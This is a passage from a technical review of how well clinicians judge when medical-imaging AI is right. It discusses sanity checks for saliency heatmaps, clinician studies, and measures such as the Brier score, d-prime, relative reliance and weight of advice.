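*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether heatmaps make sense to clinicians. Two dermatologists compared heatmaps of 100 melanomas with three features that dermatologists look for: asymmetry, irregular borders and varied colour. Grad-CAM's heatmaps agreed fully or partly with these features in 93.6% of assessments. But the model had classified all 100 melanomas correctly, so the study can't show whether heatmaps look less plausible when the model is wrong. Also, a heatmap that is red over a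 multicoloured patch of skin doesn't show that the model responded to the colours.

### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test of faithfulness. They replaced the weights a network had learned in training with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains what it learned should change a great deal.

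Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the model's weights were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same heatmaps even when all the weights were random. Their heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model. An edge detector would also outline a tumour neatly, so a plausible outline is not evidence of what the model has learned.

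When the model's weights were randomised, integrated gradients scrambled which pixels had positive and which had negative values, and the correlation with the original values fell to about zero. The bird in the photograph was still visible in the heatmap, however, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which partly reproduces the image.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which they compare to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same after shuffling, it cannot be showing how the scans relate to the diagnoses. For a network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

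Later work has qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the network's weights are randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the task and the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. When an image contains only one object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may look alike because both outline that object.

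Researchers still use the test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of network, whose heatmaps changed as they should. Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, not that it depicts their effect correctly.

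The test also casts doubt on some early evidence that heatmaps help people judge models. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps from two networks that had given the same correct answer. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated the more accurate network 1.27 points more reliable. But Guided Grad-CAM is one of the methods whose heatmaps barely changed when the test randomized a network's weights. The two networks also had different designs, which may have made one set of heatmaps look crisper regardless of what each network had learned.

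A radiologist can't tell from a heatmap's appearance which method produced it, or whether it would have looked the same if the model's weights were random, so the developer has to supply that information.

### What doctors and surgeons think of heatmaps

Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, surveyed 54 people working in medicine. They each saw ten images of the bowel, along with a model's prediction of whether each image showed a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. Each prediction came with two explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, and one made with SHAP, a method that divides the image into patches and estimates how much each patch counts for or against the prediction.

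Thirty participants thought Grad-CAM would be useful in clinical practice, three chose SHAP, and 14 wanted both. Those who liked Grad-CAM called it intuitive and user-friendly, and one explained that "the red part is mostly in the same spot as the lesion". Many found SHAP confusing. One participant suggested changing its colours to "Red for disease, green for healthy", but then the colours would no longer show whether a patch supports the prediction, which may be that there is no polyp.

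Hicks and colleagues concluded that the preference for Grad-CAM probably had more to do with superficial qualities than with an understanding of what each explanation conveys. They inferred this from comments and did not test anyone's understanding. It is sensible for a doctor whose job is to find polyps to want a red patch on the polyp, but it is a mistake to treat the patch as evidence that the prediction is right. Still, participants mostly rejected the method that shows evidence against a prediction, evidence that Grad-CAM discards.

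Surgeons were less keen on heatmaps in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from a pituitary operation, with AI outlines of the anatomy and five kinds of additional information. The saliency heatmap had the lowest average satisfaction score (3.62), and a map of the model's certainty had the highest (4.18). The surgeons did not rank the heatmap significantly above the outlines alone.

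The researchers had drawn the saliency maps by hand as illustrations. One surgeon objected that a saliency map shows where the model is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions", which is also true of real heatmaps, as the examples of the dog and the airliner show. Another noticed that the map concentrated on the most obvious boundaries and neglected the transitional areas, where surgery is most dangerous. Because the map was drawn by hand, we can learn little about real models from this second objection.

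### What an explanation can add to a prediction

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, ask what any explanation, however faithful, could teach the person who sees it. They distinguish three things that a person might understand:

- the task boundary *f*, which gives the true answer for each case;
- the model boundary *g*, which gives the model's answer for each case;
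- the model error *z*, which is 1 if *f* and *g* differ for that case and 0 if they agree.

Calibration to predictions is mainly about *z*. A person can understand *g* well enough to predict exactly what the model will output without knowing when that output is wrong.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In an emulation task, such as recognising everyday objects, people already know the right answer and the model imitates them. In a discovery task, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't know the answer. Most tasks fall somewhere in between.

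Their first theorem states that an explanation derived from the model alone can improve the understanding of *g* among people who have not seen the model's prediction. Without the explanation, these people can only guess the prediction from the case and their own knowledge, neither of which contains information about this particular model. The explanation contains such information because software computed it from *g*.

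According to the second theorem, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve people's understanding of *f* or *z* once they have seen the prediction, as they usually have in a hospital. In an emulation task, they also know the right answer, so they can already tell whether the model is wrong.

The proof for discovery tasks starts from the fact that the image and the model together determine the explanation. A Grad-CAM heatmap of a given X-ray is the same whether or not the patient has a pneumothorax, so it can't help to distinguish the two possibilities. Chen and colleagues also assume that the prediction is the best answer the model can give, so the explanation doesn't contain a better one. If there are only two possible answers, knowing whether the visible prediction is wrong means knowing the right answer, so the explanation can't reveal errors either. A person and a model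 together therefore can't outperform both the person alone and the model alone unless the person contributes some knowledge of the task.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in a text that the model has labelled as sport. The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but can't tell whether it should. An ophthalmologist is in much the same position when a model predicts sex from the retina and its heatmap highlights the optic disc. The ophthalmologist doesn't know whether the model should rely on that region.

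### How prior knowledge makes an explanation useful

According to Chen and colleagues, prior knowledge can help in two ways. First, it lets people judge relevance, meaning whether the model used information that bears on the question. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, and Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. People can see that this is a problem if they know that hairstyle doesn't determine whether someone is a nurse. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

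The second is by letting people assess mechanism, meaning whether the model used the information correctly. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because they are well educated, the judge may accept that education is relevant but believe it should lower the predicted risk.

Heatmaps are much better suited to judging relevance than mechanism. If a heatmap highlights a marker in the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist can conclude that the model used something irrelevant. But if the model treated healthy lung markings as a sign of pneumothorax, the heatmap would highlight the lung and the radiologist would see nothing wrong. To judge mechanism, a clinician needs to know what the model detected and whether that raised or lowered the predicted probability of disease.

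An explanation can also give people new knowledge, as the retinal study did after a good deal of extra work.

Chen and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge with 242 members of the public, who guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, an invented AI prediction, and which of the two features had influenced the prediction more. For some participants, the names "age" and "education" were replaced with "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the names.

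A second comparison involved the 70 participants who believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. They agreed with the same predictions 90.7% of the time when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% of the time when it highlighted age. Since the predictions were identical, the explanation must have made the difference, which shows that people use their prior knowledge to decide whether to follow a model. The cases were invented and had no right answers, so the experiment could not test whether this improves their decisions.

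A clinician who correctly judges that a heatmap highlights a relevant area may still learn little about whether the prediction is right. Suppose a pneumothorax program is right in 90% of its predictions, and its heatmap is in a sensible place for 95% of the right predictions and 80% of the wrong ones. A sensible heatmap then raises the probability that the prediction is right only from 90% to 91%, whereas an odd one lowers it to 69%. A radiologist who knows this will double-check when the heatmap is odd and be only slightly reassured when it is sensible. Such figures have to come from cases with known diagnoses, because nobody can work them out from the formula for Grad-CAM. Chen and colleagues recommend that developers supply information of this kind, such as how often the model is right when it relies on a particular feature.

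### Where the theorems' assumptions fail

Both theorems assume a rational reader who makes full use of the available information, so they describe the most that an explanation could achieve. Real readers may get less from it, like the participant who misunderstood the SHAP colours. The second theorem rules out a benefit under its assumptions, but real readers may still do worse with an explanation than without one.

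In another respect the theorems are too pessimistic. A radiologist at the end of a night shift might miss a small nodule behind the collarbone but would recognise it at once if they looked there. A heatmap over the collarbone would help by prompting a second look, even though this is close to an emulation task, in which Chen and colleagues assume that people already know the right answer and so have no use for an explanation. The heatmap would not need to be faithful, as long as it was in the right place and the radiologist could recognise a nodule. A heatmap in the wrong place could draw attention away from the nodule.

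The assumption that an explanation comes from the model alone holds for Grad-CAM but not for every visual explanation. Suppose a program labels a mole malignant and retrieves the five most similar moles from its archive, along with their biopsy results. If four of the five were benign, those patients' results give the dermatologist a reason to doubt the prediction, one that even Chen's alien could use.

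Finally, the second theorem concerns which answer a person should give, but a clinician also has to decide which predictions to double-check. Suppose a program displays only the word "pneumothorax" and an integrated-gradients heatmap. If a black image scores close to zero, the heatmap's values add up to roughly the model's probability, which might be 0.52 for one patient and 0.97 for another. "Pneumothorax" is the better guess for both, so the theorem still holds. But if the model is well calibrated, predictions like the first are right only about 52% of the time, and a clinician who could read the total would know to order a CT scan. No one can add up thousands of coloured pixels by eye, but the program could display the probability instead.

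## Measuring calibration to predictions

The most direct way to test whether clinicians know when a program is wrong is to ask them, for each image, how likely the prediction is to be right, and compare their answers with the reference standard. Researchers can also infer calibration from clinicians' behaviour, such as how often they override wrong predictions, but the same behaviour can have several causes.

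### Asking clinicians whether the model is right

To draw a clinician's calibration curve, a researcher groups the cases by the clinician's stated probability that the program's prediction is right, then plots the share of predictions in each group that were right. *Before the Clinic* (2025) describes the same plot for models, in which perfect calibration forms a diagonal line. If a radiologist says "90%" for 50 predictions and only 35 of them are right, the point for that group is at 70%, below the diagonal, and the radiologist is overtrusting the program on those cases. Asking clinicians what the program will predict is a different test, called forward simulation.

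Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested whether ten physicians in Japan could tell when an AI was right. The AI did not read images. It listed ten possible diagnoses based on the history that a patient had entered on a tablet. Each physician read 20 cases and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis, and half of the lists did. The physicians were right 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have scored by always answering "yes". They answered "no" in 36 of the 100 judgments where the list lacked the correct diagnosis, and in 13 of the 100 where the list contained it. Seven of the ten said afterwards that they expected the AI to be at least 60% accurate.

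A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a physician is 55% sure or 99% sure. It is also hard to tell what the physicians based their answers on. They made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of the cases where they judged the list correctly and in 20.8% of the others. Knowing when to trust the AI may have helped them, but a physician who recognises appendicitis can check whether it is on the list without knowing anything about the AI.

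Ventura and colleagues asked lay people who judged skin lesions to estimate the accuracy of each prediction from 0 to 100. The estimates averaged 72 and correlated at 0.87 with the participants' ratings of how much they trusted the prediction, so many participants may have based both answers on the same general feeling. Ventura and colleagues then compared the estimates with the model's performance over whole sets of cases. This comparison can show whether someone expects too much of the model on average, but not whether they expect less of it when it is wrong.

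### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, condenses such answers into one number. Let *f*ᵢ be the clinician's stated probability that the model is right about case *i*, and let *o*ᵢ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over *N* cases,

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so researchers can use the score to reward honest answers. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells were to be cancerous, and their Brier score set their chance of winning a $4 bonus. Researchers could pay clinicians the same way for judging a model.

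Now group the cases by stated probability. Group *k* has *n*ₖ cases, a stated probability *f*ₖ and a share *ō*ₖ of right predictions, and *ō* is the model's accuracy over all the cases. The score then splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *ō*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(*ō*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first part, reliability, is the gap between what the clinician stated and what happened, so zero is perfect. Resolution, which the formula subtracts, is how much the model's accuracy varies across the clinician's groups. The last part, uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right.

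Take a model that is right on 90 of 100 X-rays, and three radiologists who judge it differently.

| Stated probability that the model is right | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every X-ray | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 97.5% for 80 X-rays (78 right), 60% for 20 (12 right) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| 100% for the same 80, 20% for the same 20 | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.100 |

Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays and gets ten wrong. A radiologist who always puts the model's chance of being right at 90% is perfectly calibrated on average, but her estimates don't help her decide which X-rays to double-check. If another radiologist correctly puts the chance at 60% for 20 of the X-rays, she can double-check those 20 and find eight of the ten errors.

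The radiologist in the bottom row picks out the same 20 X-rays and would find the same eight errors, but exaggerates the risk of error and so gets a worse Brier score than the radiologist who finds none. Researchers should therefore report reliability and resolution separately. Exaggeration is probably easier to correct than a lack of resolution, because telling the radiologist that the "20%" predictions are right 60% of the time may be enough, while a radiologist with no resolution has to learn which cases are risky.

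Raw scores are also hard to compare between studies. Someone who always states the model's true accuracy will score 0.09 when that accuracy is 90%, but 0.19 when it is 75%. Small groups will differ in accuracy by chance, which makes resolution look better than it is.

### Overriding right and wrong predictions

Most reader studies record only what clinicians decide. The simplest summary of those decisions uses two rates:

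*h* = wrong predictions that the clinician overrides / all wrong predictions

*m* = right predictions that the clinician overrides / all right predictions

The error-catching rate *h* measures protection against over-reliance, and the false-override rate *m* measures under-reliance. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. If the signal is that the model is wrong, *h* corresponds to the hit rate and *m* to the false-alarm rate.

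Neither rate means much alone. A radiologist who ignored the program and flipped a coin would "catch" half of its errors on a yes-or-no question, but would also override half of its right predictions. The index *d*′ ("d-prime") combines the rates:

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*m*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For a radiologist with *h* = 60% and *m* = 10%, *d*′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5. The coin-flipper's *d*′ is 0. If we count the doubts of Sakamoto's physicians as overrides, their rates of 36% and 13% give a *d*′ of about 0.8.

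A more suspicious radiologist with *h* = 80% and *m* = 25% also has a *d*′ of about 1.5. The two are equally good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the more suspicious one needs less evidence to override the model. Which of them does better in practice, and whether either does better than the model alone, depend on how often the model is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

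*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it helps to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The improvement came from participants following right advice more often, and the paper warns against taking it as evidence that they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

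These rates measure reliance, so haste or fatigue can lower *h* even in a well-calibrated radiologist. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a clinician can also replace a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, which counts towards *h* but doesn't help the patient.

### Confidence in one's own answers

Many studies ask clinicians how confident they are in their own answers, which is easily confused with confidence in the model. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* distinguishes metacognitive bias, a general tendency to report high or low confidence, from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from the wrong ones. This resembles the distinction between reliability and resolution, but it concerns the clinician's accuracy, not the model's.

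*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) measured the bias in 227 radiologists as the gap between their average confidence and their average accuracy when they read chest X-rays without AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an additional gain of about half a percentage point of accuracy, roughly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points. The association was no longer significant when Martin instead compared confidence with accuracy in ten separate bands, so the result depends somewhat on the method.

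Knowing their own accuracy should help radiologists decide whether to follow a model. But the gap between their estimated and actual accuracy doesn't measure their calibration to the model, since it could be zero for a radiologist who has never seen the model.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

If a clinician and a model both say "pneumothorax", the clinician may have relied on the model or may have seen the collapsed lung without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording an answer before the advice appears and another one after it. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

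relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to right advice / cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right answer / cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would take all the useful advice and none of the harmful advice. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone could achieve this in practice, because some of a model's errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

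They tested the measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this seems too generous. Participants kept 71.9% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, so they gave up the other 28.1%. They therefore switched about equally often whether the advice was right (29.6%) or wrong (28.1%), as they would if they mostly kept their first answer and changed their minds at random.

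When the software also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, people switched to right advice in 38.9% of cases and to wrong advice in 30.6%. They may have gained some ability to tell right advice from wrong, though only the rate of switching to right advice had changed significantly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that many researchers report a single "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which people adopt the advice. That figure would also have risen here, but it would not have shown whether the advice people followed was right or wrong.

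The measures leave out every case where the clinician's first answer agrees with the model's advice. This is reasonable for measuring reliance, but a clinician could score 1 on both while missing every error they share with the model.

### Majority votes among pathologists

In *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the two measures to medical professionals. They asked 32 people, from medical students to specialist pathologists, to find dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours. Counting these cells helps to grade a tumour, but they are small and easy to miss. Participants first searched unaided, then searched again at least three months later with an AI that drew boxes around suspected dividing cells.

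The researchers then simulated group decisions by drawing three participants at random and keeping every cell that at least two of them had marked with the AI's help. They repeated this 100 times, and did the same for larger groups.

| | One person with AI | Majority of three with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.779 | 0.852 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.735 | 0.964 |

These are relative gains of about 9% and 31%. Groups of five, seven or nine did little better than groups of three.

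A majority vote helps because most participants did not accept the same wrong box. But if three people make mistakes independently and each has a relative self-reliance of 0.735, their majority should reach about 0.83, and the groups reached 0.96. Part of the remaining gain probably comes from the researchers also defining a group's first answer by majority vote. The group measure therefore covers only AI errors that at least two of the three members had avoided on their own, and these may be easier to recognise.

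Voting didn't make any participant better calibrated, since the researchers computed the votes after everyone had finished. Good scores on these measures can therefore reflect how a hospital combines opinions as well as what individual clinicians know. They also don't guarantee better decisions than the model's. Of the cells that groups of three marked as dividing, 90.2% were, compared with 96.1% for the AI alone.

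After the first, unaided round, participants received a report of their disagreements with the reference standard, which they could consult for two weeks. Some of the changes that the researchers counted as reliance on the AI may have come from this feedback, or from participants judging the same cell differently months later.

### Weight of advice

When a model outputs a number, a clinician can move part of the way towards it. Weight of advice measures how far:

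weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates that a fetus is 24 weeks old, sees a model estimate of 28 weeks and settles on 27, the weight is (24 − 27)/(24 − 28) = 0.75. The weight is 0 if the clinician keeps their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the model's. It is negative if they move away from the model's estimate and above 1 if they overshoot it.

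Whether 0.75 is too much or too little depends on how accurate each of them is. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

*w** = *σ*²(clinician) / [*σ*²(clinician) + *σ*²(model)]

where *σ*² is the variance of the errors. If the clinician's errors are typically twice as large as the model's, the best weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. When the errors follow normal distributions and there is no other information, Bayes' theorem gives the same answer.

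Probabilities need a different calculation. Suppose 10% of patients have a pneumothorax, a physician puts the probability for one patient at 30%, and the model puts it at 60%. If both are well calibrated and have picked up independent evidence, Bayes' theorem multiplies their odds and divides by the odds for patients in general:

(0.30/0.70) × (0.60/0.40) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 5.8

Odds of 5.8 correspond to a probability of 85%, which is higher than either estimate because both the physician and the model found evidence of disease. A physician who moved from 30% to 85% would have a weight of advice of 1.8, which looks like overshooting but would be exactly right. In practice, the physician and the model look at the same image and share much of their evidence, so the best answer would be lower than 85%. Radiologists who combine a prediction with their own reading depart from Bayesian updating, but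 a researcher can show this only by first calculating the best answer.

### Ten clinicians estimating fetal age

Nicolson and colleagues used both weight of advice and a new measure of reliance. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so they were not used to judging age by eye. The explanations matched parts of the image to parts of earlier scans. The participants' mean error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's predictions, and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. The model's own mean error was 9.4 days.

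The average weight of advice was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations, not a significant difference. The researchers did not calculate the best weight, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Using the mean errors in place of *σ* in the formula gives 0.86. However, the model was occasionally far off, and its errors had a standard deviation of 14.4 days. Accounting for these large errors by adding the squared standard deviations to the squared mean errors lowers the best weight to about 0.76. The participants therefore seem to have relied on the model slightly too little.

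Using the single best weight for every image is like saying "90%" for every X-ray. A well-calibrated sonographer would give the model nearly full weight on most images and very little on those where it was far off, but an average can't show whether anyone did this.

The new measure counts the decision on each image as appropriate if the participant moved towards a model estimate that was better than their own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was worse. 65.8% of decisions were appropriate with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, which was again not a significant difference.

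The measure doesn't account for how far participants moved their estimates or whether the change helped. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, the sonographer's first estimate is 190 and the model's is 215. A sonographer who then settles on 200 is exactly right, but this counts as over-reliance because the model's estimate was worse than the sonographer's first estimate. Anyone who copies a model that is usually better also scores well, so a figure like 65.8% should be compared with the score for copying the model every time.

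The averages don't show how much participants differed. Participants agreed with the model if they gave an age within its two-week range. Two did so on every image, with and without explanations. A third participant's agreement rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and their mean error fell by 7.1 days. They wrote that seeing which area the model was looking at had improved their trust. A fourth participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their mean error rose by 4.4 days. They had stopped revealing the model's predictions because the explanations made them "lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

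Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing known beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would improve. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

### Judging a decision by what the clinician could know

Most of these measures rely on hindsight. If a radiologist follows a prediction that had a 95% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, the decision counts as over-reliance, even though following it was the best choice at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the person and the model each are to be right, but not which is right in a given case.

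Suppose a radiologist and a program disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. Sixty are standard X-rays, where the program is right 90% of the time, and 40 are bedside X-rays, where it is right 40% of the time. Following the program every time gives 70 right answers. The ideal decision-maker follows the program on the standard X-rays and the radiologist on the bedside ones, which gives 54 + 24 = 78 right answers.

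A radiologist who also follows the program in 60 of the 100 cases, but picks them at random, gets only 54 right. Their overall reliance is ideal and they still do worse than someone who always follows the program. Guo and colleagues separate the two problems. If *R* is the ideal score, *R*ₘ the best possible score for someone who follows the model as often as this radiologist does, and *B* the radiologist's actual score, then

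*R* − *B* = (*R* − *R*ₘ) + (*R*ₘ − *B*)

The first bracket is the loss from relying on the model too much or too little, and the second is the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. (The researchers also divide both by the most that a person and a model could gain by working together.) For the radiologist who picks at random, the first loss is 0 and the second is 24. For a radiologist who always follows the program, the losses are 8 and 0.

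Measuring calibration is difficult because researchers need to know how accurate the program and the radiologist are on each kind of case. They estimate this from the study's data, and the more finely they divide the cases, the less data they have for each kind.

### Few errors, and first answers that change behaviour

Reader studies usually contain few model errors, so their estimates of *h* are imprecise. If an ophthalmologist in the study by Djoumessi and colleagues had overridden nine of the 15 wrong predictions in a set, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 80%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of the estimate takes more than 90 wrong predictions, or over 900 images if the model is right 90% of the time. Pooling the readers gives a more precise average, but if they all see the same few errors, that average may depend on whether those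 errors were easy to spot.

Researchers can add wrong predictions, as Sakamoto and Schemmer did when they made half of the advice wrong. Participants may then notice how often the model fails and become warier than they would be at work, so the study may overstate *h*, and probably *m* as well.

Asking for a first answer also changes behaviour. Ventura and colleagues note earlier findings that people over-rely less on AI when they have to commit to their own judgement before seeing its advice. Relative self-reliance may therefore look better in a study than in a hospital where the prediction is already on the screen when the physician opens the X-ray. This affects much of the evidence, since 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) collected a first answer before showing the advice. Twenty also used novices,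 so it is unclear how well the results apply to clinicians, who may defend a first diagnosis more firmly than a novice would defend a judgement about a hotel review.

Finally, people may change an answer just because they looked twice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who reassessed mammograms with AI changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. No group reassessed the mammograms without AI, so it is unclear how many of these changes the AI caused.

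## Measuring calibration to explanations

A clinician can override the right predictions and accept the wrong ones, or do the reverse, without the heatmap playing any part in it. Measures of reliance therefore don't show whether someone is calibrated to a visual explanation. Researchers use several other tests, which demand progressively more. For a chest X-ray with a heatmap, they ask the clinician:

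1. how useful or convincing the heatmap is (a rating);
2. which statements about the model follow from the heatmap (comprehension questions);
3. what the model will predict for this X-ray (forward simulation);
4. whether the model's prediction is right (error detection);
5. what the patient has, so that researchers can compare the answer with one based on the prediction alone.

Improving a diagnosis with a heatmap is a harder test than understanding the heatmap, but passing it doesn't guarantee that understanding. The heatmap may help a radiologist by drawing attention to a nodule, even if the radiologist completely misunderstands how the software produced the heatmap.

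### Ratings

Ratings of explanations are quick to collect. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses from 1 to 5. A box combined with a written report scored highest for understandability (4.18). Heatmaps scored 2.73, lower than no explanation (3.24). Participants also saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation, and about half trusted the wrong ones. Even with the top-rated combination, 32% of participants' own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

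A high rating shows that clinicians like an explanation and may be willing to use it, but not that they understand it. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, specialists rated a new method, TRAST, highest for clinical plausibility. But Adebayo and colleagues found that a heatmap can look plausible even when the network behind it has random weights.

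An explanation can also raise trust in a model without making the model more accurate. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, 13 of 30 participants trusted the AI's diagnoses, 16 were neutral and one distrusted them. Trust was significantly higher when the AI also displayed outlines of the structures in the image, although the researchers had matched its accuracy with and without the outlines.

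In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) studied how trust changes when the AI is wrong. They interviewed 27 clinicians (ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists). After an introduction to basic AI concepts, the clinicians assessed AI analyses of optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The aim was to detect eye damage from cancer drugs. The researchers used standardised rating questions to measure the clinicians' understanding, trust and readiness to use AI.

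Explanations increased trust when the AI's output matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians trusted it less after seeing the explanations, as they should have, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. But the experienced clinicians may have recognised the error from the scan itself, so their fall in trust doesn't show that they understood the explanation. The clinicians generally agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training.

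### Whether physicians look at what they rate as useful

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians' ratings of explanations with how much they looked at them. It studied treatment decisions rather than image reading. Nineteen intensive-care physicians wearing eye-tracking glasses treated a mannequin, representing a patient with sepsis, in a simulated hospital room. They chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could change their doses. The researchers had invented the recommendation, which was either safe or deliberately dangerous.

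The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, which was not a significant difference. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each kind of explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

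The study was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. The explanations for a given patient were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so examining them may not have helped physicians much. Eye tracking can show that a physician never looked at an explanation, but a long look could mean either careful checking or confusion.

### Comprehension questions

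*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports that most evaluations of explanations measure understanding, trust and performance. But "understanding" may mean either that users say an explanation is clear or that they can answer questions about it.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues used questions with right answers. They showed 200 members of the public four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement could be judged true or false from the explanation. The other sounded relevant, but the right answer was "cannot infer".

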